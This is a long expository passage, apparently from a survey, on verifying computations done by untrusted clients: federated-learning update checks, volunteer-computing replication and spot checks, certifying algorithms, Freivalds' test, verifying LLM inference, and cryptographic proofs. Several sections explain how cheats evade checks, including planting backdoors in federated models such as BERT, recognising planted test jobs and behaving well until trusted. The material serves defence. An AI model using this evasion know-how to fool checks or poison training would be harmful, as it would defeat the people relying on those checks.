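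2. In each round, it computes its update, publishes a commitment to that too, and sends the committee shares of the update.
3. The committee picks some updates at random. For these, the client must also send shares of the training examples it used.
4. The committee repeats the training step on the shares and compares the result with the client's update. If the difference is too large, it rejects the update and the client loses its deposit.

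Even an honest client's update differs slightly from the committee's, because graphics cards and multi-party computation round numbers differently. Su and colleagues measured these differences in honest runs and used them to set the tolerance. For BERT, a tolerance based on only 20 steps was so strict that the committee rejected up to 32 per cent of honest updates. With 100 steps, the committee rejected none, and no tested attack succeeded, including those designed with the tolerance in mind.

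Those tests assumed that the committee checked every update, which is slow. For five clients and 1,000 rounds with a tiny image classifier of about 62,000 parameters, checking everything would take an estimated 1,920 seconds, not counting communication. Checking 1 per cent of the updates takes 19.5 seconds and gives a 63 per cent chance of catching a client that skips the training in 100 of its 1,000 rounds. A deposit of 1.76 times the value of the saved work is then enough to make skipping unprofitable.

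Spot checks backed by a deposit work against lazy clients, but a client that wants to plant a backdoor may need to cheat only once, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image test. At a 1 per cent checking rate, such a client has a 99 per cent chance of escaping. To deter it, the deposit would have to exceed a hundred times the backdoor's value to the attacker, which may be unrelated to the cost of computing.

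Honest clients also take a greater privacy risk than in ordinary secure aggregation, because they have to share training examples as well as updates. If enough committee members collude, they can read the examples.

Even if the committee checked every round, a client could commit to false data at the start and train on it faithfully. OPFL caught clients that changed the labels on their examples after committing to them, but if the labels were wrong when the client committed to them, the committee would repeat the training step and get the same harmful update. Su and colleagues leave that attack to other defences, such as robust averaging.

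## Repeating the work: replication, spot checks and reputation

A volunteer-computing project hands out its own data, so it can give the same job to a second client and compare the answers. Honest clients that run the same program on the same input should agree, whereas classifiers or sensors that make separate observations can differ even when nobody cheats. Checking a job this way doubles the work.

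SETI@home, which searched telescope recordings for alien radio signals, had three million registered users by May 2001. It did not pay them, but a web page ranked them by how much work they had done, and some faked results to climb the ranking. *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats* (Biersdorfer, 2001) reports that cheats appeared to have tampered with fewer than 1 per cent of the work units. Even so, David Anderson, the project's coordinator, estimated that in some months half the project's resources had gone into catching them.

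The two figures are compatible because repeating every job takes the same amount of computing however many clients cheat. *SETI@home* (2025), a later account of the project, also puts the loss from running each job on two computers at 50 per cent. Some of the errors this caught were innocent, caused by volunteers running their processors so fast that they overheated or by bugs in some versions of the program.

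### Voting, spot checks and credibility

Sarmenta (2001), in *Volunteer Computing*, analysed how much repetition a project needs if a fraction f of its clients cheat. The simplest method is voting. The server sends out copies of a job until m clients have returned the same answer, then accepts that answer. Sarmenta assumes that if two cheats get the same job and both lie, their false answers match. If cheats always lie, the probability of accepting a false answer is roughly

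(cf)^m,

where c rises from about 1.7 when m is 2 towards 4 when m is large. So the error falls exponentially as the server asks for more matching answers, but it falls quickly only if cheats are rare. At f = 0.01, asking for three matching answers instead of two reduces the error rate from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. At f = 0.2, it only reduces it from 10.4 to 5.8 per cent. Voting also at least doubles the work, even for a project that would be content with a small improvement.

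Spot-checking avoids most of this repetition. With probability q, the server gives a client a test job whose answer the server already knows or will check afterwards. If the client fails, the server discards all its results from the current batch and, if possible, bans it. Since a fraction q of the computing goes into tests, the project takes 1/(1 − q) times as long, or 11 per cent longer when q = 0.1.

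A cheat does best by lying only occasionally. Suppose q = 0.1 and each client does 50 jobs in a batch. A client that always lies has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through the batch. If it lies in ten of the 50 jobs, its chance is 36 per cent, so it gets an average of 3.6 false answers accepted. No other rate of lying does much better, and making the batch longer doesn't help the cheat. Sarmenta's limit on the overall error rate is

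f/(1 − f) × 1/(qne),

where n is the number of jobs each client does in a batch and e is about 2.718. The first factor is the number of cheats per honest client, and qn is the number of tests a client can expect. With f = 0.2, the limit is 1.8 per cent. If the server then also asks for two matching answers, the voting formula gives an error rate of about 0.1 per cent, a hundredth of what voting achieves alone.

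Spot-checking doesn't need an honest majority, because it compares a client's answer with a known one. In Sarmenta's simulations, it kept the error rate to about 4.5 per cent even when 70 per cent of the clients were cheats.

Credibility, Sarmenta's own proposal, combines the two methods. The server estimates the probability that each answer is correct, and repeats the job until that probability reaches a chosen threshold. Where banned clients can return under new names, a client that has passed k tests gets a credibility of 1 − f/k. Suppose f = 0.2 and the threshold is 0.999:

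- A client that has passed 200 tests has a credibility of 0.999, so the server accepts its answer without a second copy.
- A client that has passed six tests has a credibility of 0.967. If two such clients agree, the credibility of their answer is 0.9988, which is still slightly too low.
- If those two clients disagree, each answer has a credibility of 0.492, and the server sends the job to somebody else.

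The server therefore repeats work mainly when it has little reason to trust the clients that did it.

### One false answer in a million

Suppose a fifth of the clients cheat and the project can accept only one false answer in a million. The table shows how many times longer each method takes than doing every job once.

| Method | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Voting, accepting the first answer with m matches | More than 32 |
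| Voting until one answer is m votes ahead | 16 |
| Credibility, with cheats banned for the rest of the batch | About 3 |
| Credibility, with cheats free to return under new names | About 3.5 |
| The same, with each vote also serving as a spot check | About 2.5 |

The credibility figures come from simulations, not a running project. Sarmenta simulated 200 clients doing ten batches of 10,000 jobs, with a spot-check rate of 10 per cent, and averaged 100 runs. The figure of 32 comes from using the formula to extend the simulated voting results. In this case, the formula requires 26 matching answers.

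The simulated cheats were also fairly simple, each lying at a fixed rate and deciding when to lie without consulting the others. The server was given a correct upper limit on f. If more clients cheat than the server assumes, a credibility of 0.999 no longer means that 999 answers in 1,000 are correct.

### Planted answers, and clients that recognise them

A spot check works only if the client can't tell that it is a test. Spot checks are difficult in a search where almost every correct answer is "nothing found". A client can return that answer every time without doing the work, and only a job with a known discovery in it will expose the client. Sarmenta points out that a project may have very few such jobs, and that clients can recognise them if the server keeps reusing them.

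Golle and Mironov (2001), in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, proposed planting known answers inside ordinary jobs. They called these planted answers "ringers". Suppose a project knows a message and its encrypted version, and is searching for the key that turns one into the other. Each client tries a different range of keys. A ringer scheme works like this:

1. The server secretly picks a few keys at random from the client's range and encrypts the message with each.
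2. It mixes the results with the real encrypted message and sends the client the whole list.
3. The client must return every key in its range that produces anything on the list.
4. The server gives credit only if all the secretly chosen keys come back.

With five ringers, a client that searches only half its range has a one in 32 chance of finding them all. The number of ringers should vary from job to job, since a client that knew the number could stop searching once it had found that many.

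In *Hardening Functions for Large-Scale Distributed Computations*, Szajda, Lawson and Owen show that a small change to the problem can make ringers impractical. For example, if the project has only the encrypted message and wants any key that turns it into readable text, a ringer must also be such a key, and finding one may take more work than giving every job to two clients.

A client can also recognize a ringer that is much worse than the other results it finds. In a search for the shortest route through a set of cities, the server might plant a route of length 100. A client that finds many shorter routes can guess that this one is a test, then return it to get credit and withhold the better ones.

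For problems like this, Szajda and colleagues suggest giving a small share of the jobs to two clients each, then using the best confirmed results as ringers for the remaining jobs. If 2 per cent of the jobs go out first, they will almost certainly contain at least 100 of the 10,000 best results. The server should ask for every route below a certain length, because a list of exact lengths would reveal the ringers. This needs far less computing than repeating every job, but any one project takes at least twice as long to finish, because the second wave of jobs can't start until the first is complete.

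Ringers are better at detecting skipped work than sabotage. In the key search, two clients can compare their lists and identify the real target, because it is the only item on both. They still have to search their ranges to find the ringers, but a client that finds the real key can withhold it. Anderson made a similar point to Biersdorfer, saying that ringers help show that a computer did its work but don't guarantee that its answer is correct.

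### How BOINC validates results

SETI@home moved in 2005 to BOINC, a general system for volunteer computing that Anderson's team developed. By 2018, about 30 projects and 700,000 devices were using volunteer computing, most of them through BOINC. In *BOINC*, Anderson (2018) describes the system's standard check. The server sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if they agree. Otherwise, it sends out more copies until enough results match (a quorum) or it reaches a set limit.

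Two honest computers may return different numbers because processors and mathematical libraries round differently. Each project can therefore supply a program that checks whether two results are close enough. SETI@home required frequencies to agree within 0.1 hertz and signal strengths within 1 per cent.

A tolerance doesn't work for many physical simulations, because a tiny rounding difference can grow until the two results are completely different. In *An Authentication Protocol in Web-computing*, Wong cites a protein-folding project in which the same code gave noticeably different results on Windows and Linux. For such jobs, BOINC sorts computers into classes that compute identical results, for example by operating system and processor maker. After sending a job to one computer, the server sends further copies only to computers in the same class.

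BOINC uses adaptive replication to reduce the number of jobs it sends to more than one computer. The server counts how many results in a row from each computer have matched another computer's. Once the count passes a threshold, the server replicates only some of that computer's jobs, and the chance of replication falls towards zero as the count rises. This reduces the total work from at least twice the minimum to close to the minimum. The server keeps a separate count for each version of the program on each computer, because a machine with a reliable processor may have a faulty graphics card. At SETI@home, a similar refinement reduced the overhead from half the computing power to a few per cent. A computer that failed a check there lost its trusted status until it had returned several more valid results.

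Matching answers are weak evidence if the answer is easy to guess. Most numbers that a prime search tests aren't prime, so a client can return "not prime" without doing any work and usually get credit. Anderson's remedy is to make the program also return a value that depends on the intermediate calculations. SETI@home's program had to return the best candidate signal of each type even if none was strong enough to be interesting, so the answer wasn't obvious even for an empty recording. Some prime searches now avoid the second run by attaching a proof to the result.

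### When wrong answers match

Two computers that run the same faulty program will probably give the same wrong answer. One version of SETI@home's program, for Nvidia graphics cards, did 71 per cent of the project's computing on Windows. If the server had paired Windows computers at random, both copies of about half the jobs would have run on that version, and a bug in it could have passed unnoticed. BOINC makes this worse by matching similar computers, which removes harmless differences in rounding but also some of the variety that might expose a bug.

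Volunteers can also create shared errors by passing around modified programs. SETI@home let them build their own versions, many of which were faster and later became official. The server could judge these versions only by their results, so a mistake in a widely used version would have looked like agreement among many clients.

If one person owns many clients, the server will sometimes send that person both copies of a job. Someone who owned 1 per cent of the clients would receive both copies of about 100 jobs in every million, and could fake those results without risk if the server always sent exactly two copies. Golle and Stuart Stubblebine proposed varying the number. The server would send most jobs once and some two or more times, so someone who held two copies couldn't rule out a third.

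Canon, Jeannot and Weissman, in *A Scheduling and Certification Algorithm for Defeating Collusion in Desktop Grids*, simulated larger conspiracies with 2,000 clients, using records of when real SETI@home computers had been available. The server sent each job to four clients and accepted the first answer that three of them gave. When 40 per cent of the clients always returned the same false answer, about 30 per cent of the accepted results were wrong. Sarmenta's exact formula for voting gives 32 per cent for this case. The false answers were accepted only because these clients agreed on them; if each client had invented a different one, none would have received three votes.

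Conspirators do less damage if they are divided. In another test, 80 per cent of the clients were conspirators, split into eight groups that each lied together about a quarter of the time. Only about 3 per cent of the accepted answers were wrong.

Canon and colleagues' method groups clients that tend to agree with each other and estimates how likely each group is to be lying. It also sends out the copies of a job one after another, so a conspirator must choose whether to lie before knowing whether a partner will get the same job. In 97 per cent of the simulated cases, fewer than 1 per cent of the accepted results were wrong. But the method assumes the largest group is honest, so it fails if that group is a conspiracy.

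Wong's scheme uses agreement across jobs differently. The server arranges clients in a random chain and gives each client two jobs, one shared with each neighbour. It trusts a client only if both answers match the neighbours' answers. For a false answer to be accepted, three clients in a row must cheat, instead of two on the same job. If a fifth of the clients always return false answers and those answers match, Wong's formulas give an error rate of 1.5 per cent with just under four runs per accepted result. Ordinary voting with three matching answers needs about as many runs and has an error rate of 5.8 per cent. The advantage depends on the random order, because an owner who could place three clients next to each other would pass the check every time.

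### New names and patient cheats

SETI@home could cancel a cheat's account, but the cheat could open another. Sarmenta noted that a new email address took minutes to create, and that many home users' network addresses changed each time they connected. Requiring a postal address and telephone number would keep out some cheats, but probably many honest volunteers too.

Spot checks do little to deter a cheat that can rejoin freely, because it can do one job, submit a false answer and leave before the server tests it. If cheats leave after l jobs and rejoin, Sarmenta's limit on the error rate becomes roughly f/(ql). With q = 0.1 and l = 10, this equals f, which is no lower than the limit without checks. Making batches longer doesn't help, because the cheat decides when to leave.

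Credibility deals with this fairly well by giving newcomers little trust. A client with no record can't get an answer accepted on its own, and a client that changes its name loses whatever record it had. In Sarmenta's simulations, cheating clients no longer gained anything by leaving early.

This gives clients a reason to stay and behave well for a while. In the example with a threshold of 0.999, a client must pass 200 tests before the server accepts its answers without comparing them with another client's. At a spot-check rate of 10 per cent, that takes about 2,000 jobs. If the client then lies once, the lie has a 90 per cent chance of being accepted. The chance can be higher with adaptive replication, because the server checks clients with long good records less often.

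The formula 1 − f/k doesn't allow for a client that behaves honestly at first and cheats later, because it relies on past behaviour to predict future behaviour. Sarmenta suggests giving less credibility to results that arrive later in a batch, when such a client is more likely to start cheating. Canon and colleagues also assume that clients' behaviour stays the same. They leave changing behaviour to future work, which might involve resetting the server's estimates from time to time. Either remedy would require repeating more of honest clients' work.

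For SETI@home, patient cheating was probably a minor threat, because a cheater had to fake many results to rank highly. It is a bigger threat when a single false answer is valuable, as with a backdoor in federated learning. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) describes a network for running AI models on strangers' computers, with auditors and financial penalties to discourage cheating. Its analysis assumes that auditors don't collude with the clients they check, and it lists collusion and repeated cheating among its open problems.

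### Working with a majority of bad clients

Voting fails if most clients return the same wrong result. But Augustine, Hillebrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Distributed Computing*, show how to complete a computation when any fixed share of the clients below 100 per cent is adversarial, even if the adversarial clients all cooperate. The method in an earlier paper with the same main title, by Augustine, Scheideler and Werthmann (2025), could tolerate only one adversarial client in twelve for a simple chain of tasks, and less than 1 per cent for tasks that each need the results of two others.

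The new method replaces voting with a check that each client can run for itself. A server called the supervisor divides the computation into n tasks, some of which need the results of others. It then assigns clients to each task one at a time:

1. The supervisor picks a client at random and puts it in touch with some of the clients that had the same task before it.
2. The new client checks their results. If one is correct, it keeps that result and doesn't repeat the work.
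3. If none is correct, the client asks for the results of the preceding tasks and checks those. Once it has a correct result for each of them, it does its own task.
4. The supervisor repeats this with further clients, up to a number that grows in proportion to log n.

One honest client can be enough, because later honest clients will recognise its result as correct however many false results there are. If 90 per cent of the clients are adversarial and the supervisor picks 200 for a task, the chance that none is honest is less than one in a billion. The full method must also ensure that honest clients can find each other's results. Even so, for large computations, honest clients together do each task little more than once on average, because most find a correct result and stop.

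The supervisor has to be reliable and have a full list of the dependencies between tasks. It also has to pick clients so that the chance of picking an adversary stays below a fixed limit, which still requires some protection against Sybil attacks. The machines that supply the original data and collect the final answer must be reliable too, and honest clients have to stay available until others have used their results.

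The most restrictive condition is that checking a result must take much less work than producing it. Augustine and colleagues assume that such a check exists for every task. The 2025 paper gives such checks for sorting and matrix multiplication, but none is known for many other computations.

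## Results that are cheaper to check than to compute

Augustine and colleagues' method requires results that take much less work to check than to produce. When a result has this property, the server can also check every answer on its own machine, which is called server-side checking. This needs neither a second client nor an honest majority, so a device's owner gains nothing by posing as many clients. How much work it saves depends on the task.

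| Task | Work for the client | Check by the server |
|---|---|---|
| Find the factors of a large number | Very large if the factors are large | One multiplication |
| Sort n items | About n log₂ n comparisons | n − 1 comparisons, and a check that the items are the original ones |
| Multiply two n × n matrices | n³ multiplications by the usual method | A small multiple of n², with a small chance of error |
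| Classify a photo | One run of the classifier | Usually another run |

If a client reports that 8,633 is 89 × 97, the server only has to multiply to check the answer. If the client returns a sorted list, the server checks the order by comparing each item with the next. It must also check that the client hasn't replaced any items, which is easy if the client reports each item's position in the original list. For a million items, sorting takes about 20 million comparisons, while checking takes a few million simple steps.

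A factorisation can be checked by multiplying the factors together, but the obvious way to check a classifier's output that the person in a photo is an adult is to run the classifier on the photo again.

### Certifying algorithms

A certifying algorithm returns evidence that makes its answer easy to check. Mehlhorn's *Certifying Algorithms* gives an example that amounts to splitting people into two teams so that no two friends are on the same team. An ordinary program reports only whether this is possible. If it is, a certifying program returns the teams, and the server checks that each friendship joins people on different teams. If it isn't, the program returns a ring with an odd number of people, each a friend of the next. Teams would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number.

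An old example is Euclid's extended algorithm. Given 252 and 198, it returns their greatest common divisor, 18, and the equation 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. The server checks the equation and confirms that 18 divides both numbers. The equation implies that any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 18, so no common divisor can be larger.

In 1995, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher made certifying algorithms a design principle of a large software library. These algorithms return each answer with evidence that the user can check to confirm it is correct. The evidence protects users from faulty programs, and it works just as well against a dishonest client because the check doesn't depend on how the client produced the answer. A false answer has no valid evidence, so a client can't forge any, however powerful its computer. Nobody knows of evidence this simple for most classifiers. General-purpose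 cryptographic proofs can be used instead, but they require much more computation from the client.

### Freivalds' test for matrix products

Suppose a server sends a client two n × n matrices, A and B, and receives a matrix C that should be their product. In 1979 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test C that needs no further evidence from the client. The server picks a vector r, choosing each entry at random from 0 and 1, and checks whether A(Br) = Cr. It multiplies B by r first and then A by the result, so it never multiplies two matrices.

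Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the client returns 51 in place of 50. There are four possible vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

The test catches this error half the time, and it catches any wrong matrix at least that often. Let D = AB − C, and suppose the entry in row i and column j of D isn't zero. C passes only if every row of Dr is zero, including row i. Whatever the other entries of r are, at most one of the two possible values of r_j makes row i of Dr zero. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2, while a correct one always passes.

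*Randomness in Computing* (Raskhodnikova, 2022) gives the probability of error after k independent repeats of the check as at most 2^−k, so twenty repeats bring it below one in a million. Each repeat takes three matrix-vector products, or about 3n² multiplications. For n = 10,000, twenty repeats take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for multiplying the two n × n matrices directly.

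The client may know exactly how the test works, but it mustn't know r before it returns C. If it knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C. *A probabilistic algorithm for verifying matrix products using O(n^2) time* (1993) describes a later version that needs far fewer random bits because it picks r from fewer than 4n vectors instead of 2^n.

### Catching Byzantine clients in coded computing

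*Adaptive Verifiable Coded Computing* (Tang, Ali and colleagues, 2022) applies Freivalds' test to coded computing, which adds redundancy without simply repeating jobs. Suppose a server has to multiply a matrix by a vector b. It splits the matrix into two halves, X₁ and X₂, and sends X₁, X₂ and X₁ + X₂ to three clients, one each, to multiply by b. Any two results are enough to recover the full product. If the first client is slow, the server subtracts X₂b from (X₁ + X₂)b to get X₁b.

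The server can also use the redundancy to find false results, but an established method, Lagrange coded computing, needs two extra clients for each client that returns a false result. With Freivalds' test, the server needs only one, because it tests each result separately and just has to replace the ones it discards.

To check a client's multiplication of its matrix X by a vector b, the server picks a secret random vector r and computes s = rX. When the client returns y, the server checks that r·y = s·b, which holds if y = Xb. If X has m rows and d columns, this check takes about m + d multiplications instead of md. Computing s takes as long as computing Xb, but the server does it only once for each client because the clients use the same matrices in every round of training. Tang and colleagues chose the entries of r from about 34 million values instead of 0 and 1, and did all the arithmetic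 modulo a prime of that size. A wrong y then passes a single test with probability at most one in 34 million. The server also drops clients that fail, so they have little opportunity to learn about r by trial and error.

In tests with 12 clients training a simple image classifier, the system was up to 4.2 times as fast as Lagrange coded computing. That figure comes from a test in which two clients returned false results, but Tang and colleagues had set up Lagrange coded computing to tolerate only one. When one client returned false results, their system was 9 to 13 per cent faster.

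### Checking a single matrix-vector product

If the server needs only one product y = Mx, Freivalds' test saves nothing, because computing rM takes as many multiplications as computing Mx. This matters for large language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, mostly by multiplying fixed matrices by new vectors.

In *Maverick*, Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) found a way to check such products with little computation. In their system, a hosting company runs the model and the user's own computer checks the results.

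A simple approach would be to recompute a few entries of y, chosen at random. But if y has 10,000 entries and one is wrong, checking 100 of them misses the error 99 per cent of the time. Maverick therefore uses an error-correcting code, which turns a list of numbers into a longer one. Two lists that differ in a single entry differ in many entries after encoding. The check goes like this:

1. Before anyone uses the model, someone applies the code to the matrix M. The result, Q, has the property that Qx is the encoded form of Mx.
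2. The company sends y, and the user's computer encodes it.
3. The computer picks some positions at random and compares the encoded y with Qx at those positions. It needs only one row of Q for each.

Suppose the code ensures that any two different lists differ in at least a fifth of their positions after encoding. The chance that a hundred random positions all miss the difference is then at most 0.8^100, or about one in five billion. Maverick combines the positions into one equation with random weights, which adds a chance of less than one in a billion that the errors cancel. Q contains no secret, so everyone can use one published copy, and anyone can check it against M.

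The user's computer does the rest of the model's computation, such as the steps between the multiplications. Merbaum and colleagues tested a laptop without a separate graphics card and a desktop with a modest one. With Maverick, these machines generated text from Qwen3-32B at 81 to 270 times the speed they reached alone. This comparison favors Maverick, because the model doesn't fit in either machine's memory, and the laptop alone took almost an hour to produce 128 tokens. Neither machine alone can run the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 at all, but with Maverick they generated 7 to 33 tokens a second.

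The main drawback is storage, which Merbaum and colleagues call a key bottleneck. Q has more rows than M, so the user has to store more numbers than the original matrices contain. The method also requires a model whose parameters are public. In the fast mode, the company can read the user's prompt. A private mode hides the prompt but requires a separate exchange of messages for every multiplication, which is practical only over a very fast connection.

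Many image classifiers also consist largely of matrix multiplications, so a server could check their output in a similar way if it had the photo and every intermediate result. An age-checking website that receives only the answer "adult" cannot do this check.

### Replaying what the user did

Some servers use hand-written rules to check whether a client's messages make sense. In XPilot, an open-source spaceship game, a player can't fire with the shield up, and the server ignores any attempt to do both. Plausibility checks like this take almost no computation, but each one stops only cheating that a programmer anticipated.

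A more systematic approach is to run the client's program again on the server. *Ripley* (Vikram, Prateek and Livshits, 2009) does this for web applications, which run partly in the user's browser so that they respond quickly. The browser sends the server every click and key press. A copy of the browser's program on the server processes the same events, and the server ends the connection if the two programs produce different messages. For example, if someone alters the price in a shopping cart, the copy still computes the right price.

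This repeats the client's work, but it takes few resources because the copy doesn't have to draw anything on a screen. In tests with five small applications, each event added about 120 bytes of network traffic, which compression could reduce to between 3 and 23. Each additional user used about 1.3 megabytes of server memory, compared with more than 50 for a full browser. For Hotmail, a much larger application, Vikram and colleagues estimated 1.75 megabytes per user and 0.4 per cent more traffic, but they couldn't measure the extra processor load.

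Ripley accepts whatever events it receives. A program can therefore pass by solving a sudoku and sending the right clicks, because the server's copy of the game responds to them just as the browser's copy does.

### Asking whether any legal play explains the messages

Sending every key press uses bandwidth, which is a large expense for game companies. *Server-Side Verification of Client Behavior in Online Games* (Bethea, Cochran and Reiter, 2011) describes a check, first presented in 2010, that doesn't need the key presses. The server tests whether any sequence of inputs to the genuine game could have produced the messages it received.

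The method uses symbolic execution, which runs a program with unknown inputs. Wherever different inputs would send the program down different paths, the method follows each path and records the condition for taking it. A constraint solver, which looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions, then tests whether any inputs fit both a path and the client's messages.

Bethea and colleagues wrote a game called Cap-Man to test this. A player can secretly place a bomb that explodes 3 to 15 rounds later, and the client reports only the explosion. If the client reports an explosion somewhere the player hasn't been in the last 15 rounds, the server detects the cheat because no legal play leads to that message. The conditions it checks come from the game's own code, so nobody had to write a rule about bombs.

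The check was slow, averaging 8.6 seconds per round for XPilot, or nearly five hours for about a minute of play. A shortcut specific to XPilot reduced this to roughly 25 minutes. Cap-Man is a much simpler game, and six or seven minutes of play took about ten minutes to check. A company could keep the messages and check only winners or players it suspects of cheating.

Cochran and Reiter (2013), in *Toward Online Verification of Client Behavior in Distributed Applications*, made the method faster by first trying the paths that players had often taken in earlier games. For TetriNET, a multiplayer version of Tetris, the average check took less than the 1.6 seconds between messages, though some took more than 100 seconds. Trying common paths first helps mainly with honest players, because the server still has to rule out every path to establish that a message is impossible. Cochran and Reiter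 therefore suggest limiting players' privileges while a slow check continues.

If the analysis covers every path, the method never flags an honest player. But it can't detect software that plays within the rules, such as a program that aims perfectly or reveals hidden parts of the map. A cheater can also pretend that the network lost some messages, which leaves more possible explanations for the rest.

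The method establishes that the computation was done correctly. This is a strong condition in a game, because each message must be consistent with all the earlier ones, but not in an age check.

### Statistical checks on neural networks

*CheckNet* (Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung, 2019) proposes a two-part, low-compute check that a server with the photo can use instead of running the whole classifier.

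One part of the check tests whether the classifier's output fits the input photo. The server uses a fixed random function to turn the output into a 64-bit code. It also trains a small neural network to predict this code directly from the photo. If the two codes differ in too many bits, the server rejects the result. For one classifier, this test took about 1 per cent of the computation of a full run.

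The other part makes the output hard to edit. A classifier with ten categories normally has one output for each. Comiter and colleagues gave theirs 100 outputs and chose 30 secret sets of ten, which could overlap. They retrained the last layer so that each set classifies the photo by itself. A client that wants to change "dog" to "cat" doesn't know which outputs to raise, and if it guesses badly, the sets disagree.

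They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random false result looks more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Tests on small photographs used two classifiers, MobileNet and AlexNet:

| What the client returns | MobileNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| The real output with some values raised | 0.95 | 0.97 |
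| The real output for another photo | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The last attack is the hardest to detect because all 30 sets agree, so only the comparison with the input can expose it. It is also easy to carry out, because a client that wants the answer "cat" can run the classifier on a picture of a cat and return that output without knowing anything about the secret sets. A client that knew how CheckNet works could try many pictures of cats and return the output closest to the dog's output. This would probably be harder to detect than the replayed outputs in the tests, because the random function tends to give similar outputs similar codes.

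The user can also compare the result with a smaller model's. Kumar, Aguilera and colleagues (2024), in *A Generative Framework for Low-Cost Result Validation of Machine Learning-as-a-Service Inference*, trained a small verification model to imitate a large one. The small model runs in a protected part of the processor on the machine that does the work. The user's device receives both models' probabilities for every category, and another small network judges whether the difference looks like tampering. It detected up to 98 per cent of attacks.

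The two models sometimes disagree even without tampering, and Kumar and colleagues found that genuine and falsified results overlap more as the task becomes more complex. They trained the detector against a network that generates attacks, which should make it harder to fool than one trained on a fixed set of examples. But an attacker who only needs to change a borderline verdict, such as a seventeen-year-old with a strong reason to cheat an age check, can keep the false result within the normal range of disagreement.

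Freivalds' test is much safer than CheckNet or the verification model against an attacker who knows the check. Its error bound holds for every false matrix, and the server can choose a new random vector each time. The detection rates for the other two checks come from the attacks that the researchers tried. CheckNet also reuses the same secret sets and functions for every photo, which gives a client time to study how the outputs behave. These two checks seem useful against lazy clients that return random numbers, but they offer weak protection when someone has a strong motive to change the decision.

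### Moving the decision to the server

If no quick check is good enough, the client can send the input and let the server compute the result. Many online games work this way. In XPilot, the server determines whether a ship has picked up an item, whatever the player's computer shows. Editing the result on the client then has no effect, although the client can still send false input.

For a game, the main overheads are bandwidth and delay. An industry guide that Bethea and colleagues quote recommends a limit of 4 to 6 kilobits per second for each player, which is hard to meet if the client reports every small action. Vikram and colleagues compared their replayed applications with versions that keep the important decisions on the server. Those versions would have to contact the server after every sudoku entry or every word in a typing test, instead of once or twice per session.

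An age check needs only one photo or a short video, so bandwidth and delay matter less. The company has to pay for the computing, but the loss of privacy is a bigger drawback. The phone can still run the classifier to give the user quick feedback, as long as the server makes the final decision.

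## Cryptographic proofs of correct computation

Sorting and matrix multiplication have quick checks, but most programs don't. Cryptographers can add a check to almost any program if the client does extra work. The client sends its answer along with a proof that the answer is correct, and the server can check the proof much faster than it could run the program.

### The definition and its history

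Suppose a prover claims that y = f(x), for a program f and an input x that the verifier also has. A protocol for verifiable computation must meet three conditions:

- Completeness: if y = f(x) and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if y ≠ f(x), the verifier accepts with probability at most ε, whatever the prover does.
- Efficiency: the verifier does much less work than computing f(x) would take.

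Any two of completeness, soundness and efficiency are easy to achieve together. For example, a verifier that recomputes f(x) is complete and sound, and one that rejects everything is sound and efficient.

A proof in the strict sense is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, while an "argument" is sound only against provers that can't break some cryptographic assumption, for example by finding two inputs with the same hash. Many systems now in use are arguments, although people usually call them proofs.

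In 1985 László Babai, and independently Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier asks a prover random questions and is unlikely to accept a false claim. They studied what a prover with unlimited computing power could prove, so the prover's workload didn't matter. In 1991 Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy studied proofs of ordinary computations in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*. Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed in *Delegating Computation* (2008) how a prover with realistic resources could convince a much weaker verifier.

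Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry and Bryan Parno named and formally defined verifiable computation in 2010. In their scheme, the verifier prepares a program once, which takes at least as much work as running it. After that, each input needs only one message in each direction. The scheme saves work only if the verifier has many inputs for the same program.

The early general-purpose constructions were far too slow to be practical. In 2012, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin reduced the computation required by one approach by a factor of about 10^20, but in their paper's title they still described the result as practical only "(Sometimes)".

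### The sumcheck protocol with actual numbers

Many modern systems use the sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990. It lets a prover convince a verifier that it has correctly added up a polynomial's values at every combination of 0s and 1s. Take

g(a, b, c) = ab + 2bc + 3ac.

There are eight combinations, and the values add up to 12. All arithmetic is modulo 101, although the numbers below never get that high. The protocol starts like this:

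1. The prover leaves a as a variable, adds up g over the four combinations of b and c, and sends the result, 8a + 2.
2. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to the claimed total. They are 2 and 10, which make 12.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and substitutes it for a, which gives 42. The prover must now show that the four values of g(5, b, c) add up to 42.

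The same steps then remove b and c. No sum is left, and the verifier itself computes a single value of g. In the table, the honest prover claims the true total of 12, and the cheating prover claims 13.

| Variable | Honest prover sends | Values at 0 and 1 | Cheat sends | Values at 0 and 1 | Verifier picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8a + 2 | 2 + 10 = 12 | 9a + 2 | 2 + 11 = 13 | 5 |
| b | 12b + 15 | 15 + 27 = 42 | 11b + 18 | 18 + 29 = 47 | 7 |
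| c | 29c + 35 | 35 + 64 = 99 | 29c + 33 | 33 + 62 = 95 | 2 |

With c = 2, the honest prover's last polynomial gives 93 and the cheating prover's gives 91. The verifier computes g(5, 7, 2) = 35 + 28 + 30 = 93, so it rejects the cheating prover.

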